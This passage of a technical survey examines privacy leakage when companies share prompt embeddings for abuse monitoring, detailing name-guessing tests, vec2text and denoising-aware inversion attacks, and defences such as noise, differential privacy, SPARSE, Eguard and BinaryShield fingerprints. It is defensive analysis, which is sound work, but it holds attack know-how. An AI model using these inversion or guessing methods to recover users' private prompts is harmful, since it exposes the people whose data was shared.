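| Name tried | Exact wording | Wrong wording |
|---|---|---|
| Maria Lopez | 1.000 | 0.912 |
| Maria Gomez | 0.983 | 0.915 |
| Mario Lopez | 0.978 | 0.909 |
| David Okafor | 0.921 | 0.874 |

With the exact wording, only the right name scores 1, so the recipient can be nearly certain of it. The recipient would also know if the right name were missing from the list, because nothing would score 1. With the wrong wording, Maria Gomez comes first by accident. The recipient has narrowed 1,000 employees to a few but might accuse the wrong one. It also can't clearly tell whether the right name is on the list, since some name always comes first.

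The test therefore fails when changing the name moves the vector less than the recipient's other errors do. Names aren't protected just because an encoder changes the vector very little when a name changes. A recipient with the exact wording and an unrounded vector can still distinguish a score of 0.9999 for the wrong name from a score of 1 for the right one. Rounding the vector or getting a word wrong could hide a difference that small. The test is more likely to fail on a long prompt, because one name has less effect on the vector and the recipient is less likely to guess all the other words.

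Names strongly affect the embeddings that many encoders produce. Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025), in *What is in a name?*, took film plots and made 20 versions of each, changing only the names of people and countries. The versions of a plot had an average cosine similarity of 0.742 with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and 0.885 with Google's Gemini encoder. In another example, a man called Alejandro feeds an injured bird. Of 14 encoders, 13 placed that story closer to one in which Alejandro eats the bird than to a reworded version in which a man called Jelani feeds it. The film experiment changed every name at once, so changing a single surname would usually have a smaller effect.

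In *Encoded but Exposed*, Beková and Alves (2026) ran a candidate test in which an attacker matched each embedded film description to one of 1,000 candidates. The attacker knew the encoder but had only either the films' titles or descriptions that a language model had written separately. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank across six encoders. This is the average of 1 divided by the right film's position in the ranking, so a score of 1 means the right film always came first. Random ranking would score about 0.007.

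| Text behind the vector | Attacker has titles | Attacker has its own descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Title and description | 0.95–1.00 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Description only | 0.78–0.92 | 0.70–0.82 |
| Description with names and titles removed | 0.12–0.17 | 0.43–0.51 |

The attacker's descriptions came from different sources than the originals, so the test didn't depend on knowing the exact wording. With 5,000 candidates, matching one description to another scored 0.61 to 0.73. Books were somewhat harder, at 0.44 to 0.71 with 1,000 candidates. But films and books are well documented, and a recipient will rarely have such a good description of a private person's prompt.

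Removing names before embedding stops a recipient who has only a list of names from identifying the subject, but the last row shows that the remaining details can still reveal who it is. "The head of our Leeds office, who is on sick leave" may describe only one person. Removing names also made film recommendations based on the reworded descriptions less accurate, but Manchanda and Shivaswamy found that it improved comparisons of meaning in two other tasks. A monitor that looks for types of attack might therefore lose little accuracy by removing names, although neither experiment tested such a monitor.

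Several weak matches can together identify a person. Beková and Alves also tried to find a particular user in a set of film ratings, using only a few ratings known to be that person's. They added up the best matches for each user, and a small number of known ratings was often enough. Similarly, if the vectors arrive with account numbers, a recipient who knows several things a person has asked about could look for an account whose vectors match them all.

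### Why a monitor that can match can also guess

The candidate test uses the same calculation as the monitor, which suggests that no form of sharing can fully prevent the test.

1. A useful monitor must recognise a known prompt when someone rewords it. Given a known text g and a hidden prompt x, it must be able to answer whether they mean much the same thing.
2. Anyone who can get that answer for texts of their own choosing can use it to test guesses about x.

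Anyone who can choose the texts for a useful monitor can therefore learn something about the hidden prompts. This applies to fingerprints and encrypted prompts as well as plain vectors, as long as the system can still match reworded text.

The conclusion doesn't imply that anyone can reconstruct a prompt, and a recipient learns only about the guesses it thinks to make. Still, plain vectors reveal more than monitoring requires. A monitor only needs to detect whether two requests are alike, but a plain vector gives the recipient precise scores for unlimited guesses and may contain enough information to recover a name. A better design could remove much of that extra leakage.

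**Limiting queries.** Limiting the number of comparisons helps only if someone other than the recipient performs them. Limiting queries to the encoder protects even less against this kind of guessing than against inversion, because the recipient can embed each guess once and compare it with every vector it holds. With 1,000 queries, the recipient can test 1,000 guesses against a million prompts, whereas Zero2Text needs more than 1,000 queries to attack a single vector.

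**Giving coarse answers.** A central service could keep the vectors and answer only "match" or "no match". With a threshold of 0.90, all four names in the exact-wording column above would produce a match, so the recipient would learn that someone was facing a warning but not who. The protection is incomplete because, with the wrong wording, the first three names would match and David Okafor's would not. A recipient could look for wordings that score close to the threshold, where a different name might change the answer.

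Coarse answers can also reveal more as they accumulate. *More Than You Expect!* (2026) considers a server that searches encrypted records and has access only to the record numbers each search returns, not to scores or rankings. Records that keep appearing together are probably about similar things, so the server can gradually map which records are related. With outside information about a few of them, it may be able to infer what the others are about.

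**Hiding the encoder.** Experiments in *Metric-Normalized Posterior Leakage (mPL)* (2026) confirm that a recipient who uses the wrong encoder usually learns less, although the difference was small for the most modern type of attack model tested. Beková and Alves found another way to identify a public encoder. They trained a small network for each candidate encoder to compress and restore that encoder's vectors. The network that restored the exposed vectors most accurately always belonged to the right encoder. This method needed no known text, but it works only if the right encoder is among the candidates.

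A company could scramble its vectors with a secret key, so that only someone with the same key can make comparable ones. A thief without the key couldn't test guesses in the ordinary way. But a partner that matches its own prompts against the vectors needs either the key or a service that applies it, and can use either to test a guess. A key therefore protects much better against outsiders than against partners.

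**Controlling the list.** The second premise fails if recipients can't choose the texts. A central service could compare hidden prompts only with an approved list of known attacks and report only the matches. Ordinary partners then couldn't test guesses about anyone's private life. But a partner allowed to submit new attacks could include a personal question among them, so someone would have to review every entry. The list would also have to change as attackers find new methods. And the service couldn't do what Clio allows, which is to find suspicious patterns that nobody had thought to look for.

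## Adding noise to the vectors, and training them to resist

A plain vector gives a recipient far more precision than a monitor needs for matching. The simplest way to blur it is to add a small random number to each coordinate before sharing it:

y = φ(x) + σg

Here φ(x) is the prompt's embedding, and g is a list of d independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. σ sets the strength of the noise. This is Gaussian noise, and most tests on embeddings use σ = 0.01.

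Noise of σ = 0.01 per coordinate has a typical length of σ√d = 0.01 × √768 ≈ 0.28 in 768 dimensions. In so many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given vector, so adding this noise to a vector of length 1 gives a vector of length about √(1 + 0.077) ≈ 1.04. Its cosine similarity to the original is therefore about 1/1.04 ≈ 0.96. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* reports a measured similarity of 0.966 for the encoder GTE-base but 0.918 for GTR-base. One possible reason for the lower value is that the GTR-base vectors were shorter than 1, since the same noise changes the direction of a short vector more.

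### Why small noise looked like a solution

In 2023, Morris and colleagues tested Gaussian noise as a defense against their own attack, vec2text. They used GTR-base embeddings of 32-token texts and ran ten rounds of correction. To check whether the noisy vectors were still useful, they measured search quality with NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a system ranks its first ten results.

| Noise per coordinate (σ) | Search quality | BLEU of the reconstructions |
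|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

At 0.01, search was only 2% worse, while BLEU fell to 13% of its original value. At 0.1, the vectors were useless for search.

Search still worked at the smaller noise level because very little of the noise points in the direction of any one query. The dot product of a noisy vector with a clean query of length 1 typically changes by only 0.01, however many dimensions there are. Vec2text uses the whole vector, so the full displacement of 0.28 affects it. Two noisy copies of the same prompt score only about 0.93, so a monitor that compares two noisy vectors would need a lower threshold, but it could still find matches.

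Unfortunately, a recipient can still test guesses for the same reason. In the previous section's invented example of a warning letter, "Maria Lopez" scored 1.000 and "Maria Gomez" 0.983 when the recipient knew the exact wording. Noise of 0.01 would typically change that gap of 0.017 by about 0.002, so the right name would almost always still come first. This calculation assumes the recipient can run the encoder without noise, but it suggests that the noise disrupted vec2text without removing the name from the vector.

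Morris and colleagues trained their inverter only on clean vectors, and they warned that training with noise might improve the inverter. They also pointed out that a low BLEU score doesn't rule out coarser inferences, such as which area of medicine a note concerns.

### What a privacy guarantee requires

Local differential privacy sets a limit on what a shared output can reveal to any attacker. A procedure M, which turns a prompt into whatever the company shares, satisfies it if

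Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ O]

for every pair of prompts x and x′ and every set of outputs O. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives stronger protection. With ε = 1, no output can be more than 2.7 times as likely for one prompt as for another. With ε = 10, the limit is about 22,000 times. A recipient can process the output in any way, including by removing noise, without weakening the guarantee.

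A company that raises the noise until vec2text fails has learned something about vec2text, but it hasn't shown that any such limit holds. For Gaussian noise, it is possible to calculate how strongly a shared vector favours the true prompt x over an alternative x′. The natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio is on average

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖² / (2σ²)

Two unrelated prompts whose unit vectors are at right angles have a squared distance of 2. With σ = 0.01, the log-likelihood ratio then averages 10,000, so the vector is typically e^10,000 times as likely under the true prompt as under the other. The Lopez and Gomez prompts are much closer, with a squared distance of 0.034, but the factor is still about e^170. Lowering the average for unrelated prompts to 1 would take σ = 1, but search had already collapsed at σ = 0.1.

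(Strictly, no amount of Gaussian noise satisfies the definition, because rare, extreme outputs break any limit. Researchers therefore use a relaxed version with a second number, δ, which is roughly the probability that the limit fails.)

*TextCrafter* (Tang, Jiang and Niu, 2025) tested text classifiers on four datasets under a relaxed privacy guarantee. With ε = 4 and δ = 0.00001, their accuracy fell from 86–98.5% to 52.5–63%. The guarantee still allowed an output to be about 55 times as likely for one prompt as for another.

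Local differential privacy makes monitoring harder because it requires a request for help with picking a lock and a request for a poem to produce nearly the same range of outputs, while a monitor needs to tell them apart. A variant called metric local differential privacy replaces e^ε with e^(ε·d(x, x′)), where d(x, x′) is the distance between the two embeddings. Similar prompts must be hard to distinguish, but very different ones need not be. This suits matching better, since it could hide which patient a letter is about while revealing that it concerns a biopsy. But it protects a name only if changing the name barely moves the vector, and how much protection a given ε provides depends on the length of the vectors.

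### An attack that expects the noise

*Denoising-Aware Inversion*, published in August 2026, confirmed Morris and colleagues' suspicion. Its attacker can query the encoder only through a service that adds fresh noise to every vector it returns, and never obtains a clean vector for the prompts it is trying to recover.

Such a service disrupts vec2text twice, because it adds noise to the target vector and separate noise to the vector of each guess. The difference between the two vectors, which guides the corrector, therefore contains noise with a typical length of √2 × 0.28 ≈ 0.39. As the guess improves, the real difference shrinks but the noise doesn't, so the corrector increasingly responds to noise.

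The new attack adds a denoiser, a small network h that estimates the clean vector from the noisy one. Training a denoiser normally requires the clean vectors as correct answers. The attacker instead uses a formula that the statistician Charles Stein published in 1981, which estimates the denoiser's squared error from noisy vectors alone:

‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² · div h(y) − dσ²

The first term measures how far the denoiser moves the vector. The divergence, div h(y), measures how much each output coordinate changes with the same input coordinate. For example, a denoiser that does nothing has a first term of 0 and a divergence of d, so its estimated error is dσ² ≈ 0.077, the average squared length of the noise it leaves in place. Training reduces the estimate by making the denoiser less sensitive to small changes without moving the vectors too far.

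The attacker trains vec2text's first-guess model on the denoised vectors, then tunes it together with the denoiser so that the denoiser preserves information that helps recover text. Finally, the attacker trains a corrector that receives denoised versions of both the target and the guess.

The table shows results with σ = 0.01 on texts of up to 32 tokens. The test texts were web search passages and questions similar to the training data.

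| Attack | GTR-base: BLEU | GTR-base: token F1 | GTE-base: BLEU | GTE-base: token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2text, no noise anywhere | 62.5 | 87% | 43.9 | 76% |
| Vec2text trained on clean vectors | 13.5 | 50% | 8.5 | 32% |
| Vec2text trained on noisy vectors | 19.2 | 58% | 12.5 | 40% |
| Denoising-aware inversion | 48.8 | 77% | 31.5 | 63% |
| ZSinvert | 1.3 | 15% | 1.0 | 12% |

Retraining vec2text on noisy vectors helped only a little, while the full denoising attack reached more than 70% of the BLEU score that vec2text achieved without noise. It did so even though the denoiser, before the joint tuning, had reduced the squared error by only 29% for GTR-base and 24% for GTE-base.

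ZSinvert did very badly, even though its reconstructions had cosine similarities of 0.86 and 0.96.

The result most relevant to monitoring comes from a collection of toxic prompts that was not in the training data. On GTR-base, the denoising attack scored a BLEU of 72 on these prompts, compared with 81 without noise and 21 for vec2text trained on noisy vectors. It also worked on Python code (51) and medical exam questions (49). It scored only 8 on news articles, but vec2text scored only 10 on them even without noise.

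Varying the noise wouldn't help much. An attack trained at σ = 0.01 reached a BLEU of 49 when the noise was 0.005 and 40 when it was 0.02. With 768 dimensions, an attacker can also estimate σ to within about 1% by sending the same text ten times and measuring how much the returned vectors vary.

The results don't include figures for exact matches or recovered names, so they don't show how many of the full names that vec2text recovered from clean vectors could still be recovered after noise is added. They may also understate the risk from a partner that runs the encoder itself, because that partner can embed its guesses without noise and train the denoiser on clean vectors. The attacker in the experiments could do neither.

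Noise doesn't reliably stop the attacks that need less access, either. Kim and colleagues report that neither added noise nor differential privacy adequately protects against Zero2Text. Chen and colleagues found that none of the defences they tried was effective against ALGEN. Even without noise, both attacks recover mainly the subject and scattered words, and a small amount of noise probably leaves most of that information intact.

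### When the same prompt is shared more than once

The August attack works from a single noisy copy of each prompt. If a company adds fresh noise every time it shares the same prompt, a recipient can average the copies. Independent errors partly cancel, so the average of n copies has noise of

σ / √n

Averaging 100 copies reduces noise of 0.01 to 0.001 and raises the similarity to the clean vector from about 0.96 to 0.9996. In Morris and colleagues' test, vec2text, which had not been adapted to noise, kept 90% of its BLEU score at a noise level of 0.001.

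Repeats are common in the traffic that safety monitoring targets. Networks of fraudulent accounts may send one prompt thousands of times, and a company might export the same records twice or send them to several partners who compare what they received. A recipient can often recognise the copies, because their similarity to each other is about 0.93. Repeats also weaken differential privacy. If each copy has a privacy budget of ε = 0.1, the guarantee for 100 copies together may be as weak as ε = 10.

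A company can prevent this averaging by adding the same noise each time a prompt recurs. It could calculate the noise from the prompt and a secret key instead of storing it. All 100 copies would then be identical, and averaging them would reveal nothing new.

Each prompt still needs its own noise. If the company added the same noise to every vector, a recipient who knew the prompt behind one vector could work out the noise and subtract it from all the others. The key also has to stay secret, because a recipient who had it could generate the noise, add it to the vector for a guessed prompt, and look for an exact match.

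Reusing noise has two weaknesses. Recipients can tell which prompts are identical, although a monitor may want them to know that. Adding a full stop to a prompt also produces entirely new noise while hardly changing the underlying embedding, so someone with the embeddings of many slight variations of a prompt can still average out the noise.

### SPARSE: more noise where the secrets are

Uniform noise obscures the whole prompt, even if its author only wants to hide a name or a diagnosis. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes SPARSE, a defence that concentrates the noise in the dimensions that reveal chosen words.

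The user first chooses what to protect, such as names or diseases. SPARSE takes sentences that contain those words and makes copies without them. It then trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart, along with a mask that gives each dimension a weight between 0 and 1. Training rewards the mask for switching off as many dimensions as it can, so those that stay on should be the ones that reveal the chosen words. SPARSE draws a noise vector z with a probability density proportional to

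exp(−ε‖z‖_M), where ‖z‖_M = √( Σᵢ zᵢ² / (mᵢ + 0.000001) )

and mᵢ is the weight of dimension i. A high weight allows large noise in that dimension, and a weight near 0 allows almost none.

Tsai and colleagues tested three attacks on GTR-base vectors of short sentences, retraining each attack on the protected vectors. They measured the share of sensitive words that appeared in the attacker's output. They assessed usefulness by comparing the vectors' similarity scores for pairs of sentences with reference scores.

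| | No protection | SPARSE, ε = 10 | SPARSE, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2text: sensitive words recovered | 60% | 19% | 4% |
| GEIA: sensitive words recovered | 25% | 16% | 7% |
| Word classifier: sensitive words recovered | 53% | 30% | 18% |
| Correlation with reference scores | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.34 |

The paper's main comparisons use vec2text, the strongest attack on unprotected vectors. But after SPARSE added its noise, the simple word classifier recovered the most, still finding 30% of the sensitive words at ε = 10. Putting the noise in selected dimensions made only a modest difference. With uniform noise at the same ε, vec2text recovered 22% of the words, and the correlation was 0.61.

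These adaptive attackers had trained on the protected vectors, but none used a denoiser. In the August experiments, the denoiser made far more difference than retraining. The formula for training that denoiser assumes Gaussian noise, so an attacker would have to adapt the formula to SPARSE. An attacker with the encoder could train a denoiser without the formula, using clean and protected vectors of the same texts.

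SPARSE satisfies metric local differential privacy, but only with distances measured by ‖·‖_M. A difference between two prompts in a dimension with weight 0 counts about 1,000 times as much as the same difference in a dimension with weight 1, so the guarantee gives almost no protection in the dimensions that SPARSE leaves alone. The values of ε are also hard to interpret. By the formula, uniform noise with ε = 10 would have an average length of about 77 in 768 dimensions, which would overwhelm a unit vector. Since the similarity scores were preserved, the experiments must have used much longer vectors or scaled the noise down.

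On clinical notes, SPARSE with ε = 10 reduced recovery of diseases from 70% to 18% and of the patient's sex from 88% to 28%. Always guessing "male" would probably be right about half the time, so the 28% shows only that the reconstructions often omitted the patient's sex or got it wrong. The vectors may still reveal it.

A monitoring service would also struggle to list every secret in advance. When Tsai and colleagues protected individual days of the week, recovery fell by 76% for those words, 46% for the other days, and only 12% for unrelated words. A password or a product's code name would have little protection unless the service had listed it.

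An alternative is to delete sensitive words before embedding the text. This reduced the correlation with the reference scores from 0.74 to 0.59, while SPARSE with ε = 20 kept it at 0.73. At that setting, though, vec2text still recovered 37% of the sensitive words, whereas deletion removes every sensitive word that the detection software finds.

### TextCrafter: a network that chooses the noise

TextCrafter uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to choose a change for each vector. The reward is higher when the changed vector stays close to the original, when a classifier detects little personal information in it, and when it lies near the centre of a group of other vectors. A second part of the network outputs a direction for each vector, and TextCrafter removes the part of the change that lies along that direction. It then scales the change to a fixed length.

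In Tang and colleagues' main test, that length was 2.5, about nine times the length of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 in 768 dimensions. Vec2text's BLEU score fell from 82–95 to below 3, and classification accuracy fell from 86–98.5% to 74.5–79%. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 gave similar privacy but lower accuracy, at 63–73%.

Those accuracy figures are a poor guide to how well a monitor could match prompts, because Tang and colleagues tested usefulness only on classification. A classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative needs one broad distinction, while a monitor has to find a particular request among many thousands. Gaussian noise of 0.1 still allowed 63% to 73% accuracy in Tang and colleagues' tests, but it made search almost impossible in Morris and colleagues' experiments.

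The TextCrafter paper tests only one attack, Vec2text. It assumes that the attacker does not have the TextCrafter network, and it reports no test with an inverter trained on the network's output. But a recipient who is also a customer could collect such training data without having the network. The paper's "theoretical guarantees" don't fill this gap, because they establish how far TextCrafter moves a vector but set no limit on what a recipient can learn from the result. The paper calls ε a privacy budget, but it is only the length of the change.

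### Eguard: rewriting the vector for a particular task

Liu, Yao and colleagues, in *Eguard*, pass each embedding through a large network that produces a new vector. They train this network, called a projection, to minimise

task error + α · I(text; new vector) + β · I(keywords; antonyms)

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term keeps the vector useful for a chosen task, and the second penalises any information the vector retains about the text. The third is meant to keep opposites such as "hot" and "cold" apart. Mutual information between text and vectors is too hard to calculate directly, so other networks estimate it during training.

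Eguard's results look much better than anything achieved with noise. On vectors from the T5 encoder, a one-pass inverter similar to GEIA scored a token F1 of 94% to 98% without protection and 4% to 5% with Eguard. Eguard lowered accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews only from 94.3% to 93.8%, whereas one defence based on differential privacy lowered it to 60.7%. Inverters built on larger language models did no better against Eguard.

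The tests with adaptive attackers appear in an earlier, longer version of the work, *Mitigating Privacy Risks in LLM Embeddings from Embedding Inversion* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), in which the attacker had full access to the defence. An inverter trained on a large number of protected vectors reached an F1 of about 6%. Another attacker trained a network to undo the projection and recovered fewer than 8% of tokens. The two versions describe different training objectives, and only the later one includes the term for antonyms. Yet they report identical scores for T5, so it is unclear whether the adaptive tests apply to the later design.

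None of these attackers re-embedded its guesses, as vec2text does, although an attacker with access to Eguard's projection could.

One of Eguard's results suggests that such an attacker could do much better. Searches using the protected T5 vectors still found the most similar question in a collection with 96.7% accuracy, compared with 96.9% before protection. A recipient who had the projection could run a candidate test with a long list of likely questions. If rewordings of a question stay that close together, the best match would often share far more than 4% of its words with the original. The low F1 may therefore reflect the inverters' failure to use information that Eguard left in the vectors.

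Eguard's task also has to be known in advance, since Liu and colleagues train the projection on the same kind of task they later use to measure its usefulness. A company can't specify the task so precisely if its monitor searches for new kinds of misuse. Both protection and accuracy fell when the researchers applied a projection trained for one encoder to another, so a company that changed encoders would probably have to retrain Eguard.

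### Which protections have faced an adaptive attacker

| Protection | Most demanding test | Result | Standing against an adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.01 | Denoising-aware inversion | BLEU of 49, compared with 63 without noise | Broken for short texts |
| Local differential privacy | None needed, because the limit is proved | Classification accuracy of 52.5–63% with ε = 4 | Holds, but costs a great deal of accuracy |
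| SPARSE, ε = 10 | Three attacks retrained on protected vectors | 16–30% of sensitive words recovered | Partly tested, without a denoiser |
| TextCrafter | Vec2text, with no reported retraining | BLEU below 3 | Not tested by its creators |
| Eguard | Retrained inverter, and a network to undo the projection | F1 of about 6%; under 8% of tokens | Partly tested, without re-embedding of guesses |

Eguard has the best scores of the defences that keep the vectors useful, but its creators ran all the tests of it reported here. Gaussian noise also looked strong for almost three years, until somebody built an attack specifically for it.

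Eguard is also less secure when companies share vectors, because a partner that does its own matching needs the projection and can use it to attack the vectors it receives. Adding noise requires no shared secret, since a partner can compare its own clean vectors with the noisy ones. But the partner can also use the encoder that produces its clean vectors to train a denoiser.

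## Sharing short binary fingerprints instead of vectors

Quantisation also makes an embedding less precise, by storing each of its numbers in fewer bits. Databases already do this to save space. An embedding normally uses 32 bits per number. Rounding to 8 bits barely changes the vector, while keeping only one bit reduces it to a string of ones and zeros. BinaryShield, the Microsoft researchers' proposal for sharing evidence of attacks between services, keeps one bit per number and then flips some of the bits at random.

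### Rounding each number to 8 bits

Seputis and colleagues tested two kinds of 8-bit quantisation as a defence against vec2text. The simpler kind scales the vector so that its largest number becomes 127, then rounds every number to a whole one:

q = round(127 · φ(x) / max φ(x))

If the largest number is 0.12, for example, 0.0300 becomes 32. The recipient multiplies by 0.12/127 to convert it back, which gives 0.0302.

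The table shows the results for GTR-base. The inverter was the published one, which had trained only on unrounded vectors.

| Text | Search quality before | Search quality after | BLEU before | BLEU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArguAna (arguments) | 0.281 | 0.281 | 59.1 | 19.0 |
| FiQA (financial questions and answers) | 0.207 | 0.206 | 38.5 | 16.0 |
| NFCorpus (medicine and nutrition) | 0.246 | 0.245 | 63.1 | 20.7 |
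| Quora questions | 0.844 | 0.844 | 35.9 | 27.3 |
| SciFact (scientific abstracts) | 0.261 | 0.256 | 56.6 | 24.2 |

Search performance hardly changed, while BLEU fell by more than half on four of the five datasets. The other quantisation method, which also shifts the scale to fit the vector's lowest number, gave nearly identical results.

It isn't clear why such light rounding did so much damage. In a vector whose largest number is 0.12, the typical rounding error is about 0.0003 per number. In Morris and colleagues' tests, Gaussian noise three times that size lowered vec2text's BLEU score by only a tenth. Even if the largest number were 0.5, the rounding error would only be about as large as that noise. Differences in the texts and settings may explain part of the gap. *VectorSmuggle* (2026), a paper on hiding stolen data in embedding databases, also found that a common form of 8-bit storage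 left cosine similarities unchanged to three decimal places.

The rounded vectors therefore probably retain nearly everything an attacker needs. Seputis and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the rounding scheme could train an inverter on rounded vectors or try to restore the lost detail. They didn't test this, but *Denoising-Aware Inversion* later showed that a similar approach works well against Gaussian noise. Rounding is also predictable, so a recipient can embed a guessed prompt, round the result the same way and look for an exact match.

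### How BinaryShield makes a fingerprint

Reducing each number in a vector to one bit removes far more detail. Gill and colleagues designed BinaryShield so that a service that has flagged a suspected attack can warn other services in the same company. It works in five steps.

1. **Redact the prompt.** Software looks for names, phone numbers, account numbers and similar details, and replaces each with a placeholder. "Transfer $5000 from John Smith's account 123456789" becomes "Transfer [AMOUNT] from [PERSON]'s account [ACCOUNT]".
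2. **Embed the redacted text.** The tests used an encoder based on the open model ModernBERT and one of OpenAI's commercial encoders.
3. **Keep only the signs.** Every positive number becomes 1, and every other number becomes 0.
4. **Flip some bits at random.** The service keeps each bit with probability p and otherwise reverses it.
5. **Send and compare.** The other services fingerprint the prompts in their own logs in the same way and look for similar fingerprints. They report back only how many matches they found.

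An embedding with just eight numbers shows what happens in steps 3 and 4.

| Stage | Values |
|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.42, −0.10, 0.33, −0.51, 0.02, −0.27, 0.18, −0.36 |
| Signs | 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 |
| After random flips | 1 0 1 0 1 **1** 1 0 |

Both 0.42 and 0.02 become 1, so the fingerprint no longer shows which was larger. Slightly rewording the prompt could easily push 0.02 below zero but would probably leave 0.42 positive. The original and reworded prompts therefore share most, but not all, of their signs. To compare two fingerprints, a service counts the positions at which they differ (the Hamming distance) and reports a match if the count is at or below a chosen threshold.

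Step 4 is called randomised response. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 for surveys with embarrassing questions. If a private random draw sometimes reverses people's answers, nobody can be sure what any one person's true answer was, but researchers can still estimate the overall percentages. In BinaryShield, the probability of keeping a bit is

p = e^α / (e^α + 1)

With a smaller α, more bits flip. The main tests use α = 2, which gives p = 0.881, so about 12% of bits flip, or about 92 in a 768-bit fingerprint.

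### How well the fingerprints match

Gill and colleagues had GPT-4o reword real jailbreak prompts. Half the pairs in their test were a jailbreak prompt and its reworded version, and half were two unrelated harmless prompts. They compared BinaryShield with SimHash, an older method that gives texts similar binary fingerprints if they share most of their words. When GPT-4o replaced up to ten words with synonyms, both methods were almost perfect. On full paraphrases, BinaryShield reached an F1 of 0.94 at α = 2, and SimHash reached 0.77.

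BinaryShield's F1 of 0.94 still allows many false alarms. Its precision was 0.92 and its recall 0.95, which means that, with equal numbers of attack pairs and harmless pairs, it wrongly matched about 8% of the harmless pairs. At that rate, comparing one attack with 100,000 harmless prompts would produce about 8,000 false matches. A real service would need a stricter threshold, which would miss more paraphrases. Gill and colleagues also chose the threshold on their own test data, and they caution that it may not suit other attacks.

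Another test ranked log entries by similarity instead of applying a threshold. The log held 100,000 entries, a mix of reworded attacks and real chatbot conversations. BinaryShield at α = 2 ranked the right entry first for 79.2% of attacks and in the top five for 92.9%, compared with 85.3% and 96.5% for full vectors. Searching for 968 attacks took 0.38 seconds with fingerprints and 14.52 seconds with vectors.

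Every attack in this test had a counterpart in the log, so the results don't show how a service would decide that a new attack had no match. The paper's storage figures also imply that these fingerprints had 3,072 bits, four times as many as in the paraphrase test. Longer fingerprints also give a recipient more information about each prompt.

### What the privacy guarantee covers

Gill and colleagues write that the random flips make it "practically impossible" to reconstruct a prompt, but they didn't test this, and they describe resistance to reconstruction as outside the paper's focus. The attacker in their threat model sends malicious prompts and never sees a fingerprint, so the threat model doesn't cover a curious or compromised recipient.

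They also argue that privacy remains as long as some bits flip. But a 768-bit fingerprint with 92 wrong bits is still much closer to the original than a random one, which would have about 384 wrong. The calculations below, which are not in the paper, estimate how much protection the flips provide for a fingerprint of this length at α = 2.

The guarantee applies to one bit at a time. A given bit is at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely under one prompt as under another. Because the flips are independent, these factors multiply. If two prompts have opposite signs in all 768 positions, the limit for the whole fingerprint is

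(e²)⁷⁶⁸ = e^1,536

The whole fingerprint therefore has a worst-case local differential privacy budget of ε = 1,536, which is so high that it guarantees almost no privacy.

Most pairs of prompts differ less than in the worst case. Two unrelated prompts differ in about half their signs, and the log-likelihood ratio then averages about 585, compared with 10,000 for Gaussian noise of σ = 0.01. Random flips hide much more than that noise does, but a recipient who knew that a fingerprint came from one of two unrelated prompts could still tell which one.

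#### Testing a guess

Every participating service has the redaction software and the encoder, so it can make an unflipped fingerprint of any text. If it guesses the prompt correctly, its fingerprint will differ from the shared one in about 92 places, give or take 9. An unrelated text will differ in about 384, give or take 14. Unrelated real prompts may differ in somewhat fewer places, because many encoders give even unrelated texts broadly similar vectors. Still, the gap is wide enough that a recipient could test millions of guesses with little risk of mistaking an unrelated text for the right one.

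Small differences are harder to detect, but many would still be visible. In the earlier warning-letter example, the versions naming Maria Lopez and Maria Gomez had a cosine similarity of 0.983, or an angle of about 11 degrees. If the embeddings point in no special direction, the share of signs that differ is roughly that angle divided by 180 degrees, which gives about 45 of 768. If redaction had missed the name, the wrong guess would differ from the shared fingerprint in about 126 bits and the right one in about 92. The random flips would typically change that gap of 34 by only about four, so the right name would almost always rank first.

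Repeated prompts make this even easier, because BinaryShield flips a new random set of bits each time. A recipient with five fingerprints of the same prompt could take a majority vote on each bit and reduce the number of wrong bits from 92 to about 11.

#### How much information survives

The flips limit how much text a fingerprint can convey. For d bits that each flip with probability f, the maximum, called the channel capacity, is

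C = d · [1 + f log₂ f + (1 − f) log₂(1 − f)]

With d = 768 and f = 0.119, C is about 363 bits. A good language model can compress ordinary English to very roughly one bit per character. The prompts that Elaasar and Lopes tested had 60 to 80 characters, so even at two bits per character they would need no more than 160 bits.

That doesn't prove that anyone can recover a prompt from its fingerprint. Reaching the full 363 bits would take a code designed to correct random flips, with every bit adding new information. But many of an embedding's signs may reflect the same feature of the text, and most may stay the same when someone rewords it. If two wordings produce identical signs, no attack can tell which one the user typed. Even if the fingerprint contains enough information to identify the text, an attacker still needs a practical way to find it. A capacity of 363 bits therefore doesn't settle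 whether exact recovery is possible, though a capacity below what a typical prompt needs would have ruled it out in most cases.

### Reconstruction from similar codes

Nobody appears to have published a reconstruction test on BinaryShield's fingerprints. The closest evidence comes from *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on private document search. Its system uses an encoder trained for the purpose to turn each text into a 256-bit code. It protects a search query by adding noise to the vector before taking the signs. In the version shown below, that noise flips at least a tenth of the bits by a rough calculation, which is close to BinaryShield's 12%.

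| Attack | Plain vector | Binary code | Binary code with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZSinvert: reconstructions close in meaning | 92% | 59% | 25% |
| GEIA: token F1 | 55% | 37% | 24% |
| Predicting the topic of a news article: macro-F1 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Predicting which of 50 people wrote a message: macro-F1 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Hua and colleagues tested ZSinvert on 100 web passages and counted a reconstruction as close if its cosine similarity to the original, measured with a separate model, was at least 0.8. For the other attacks, they trained a new model on each kind of output, so those attacks were adapted to the protection.

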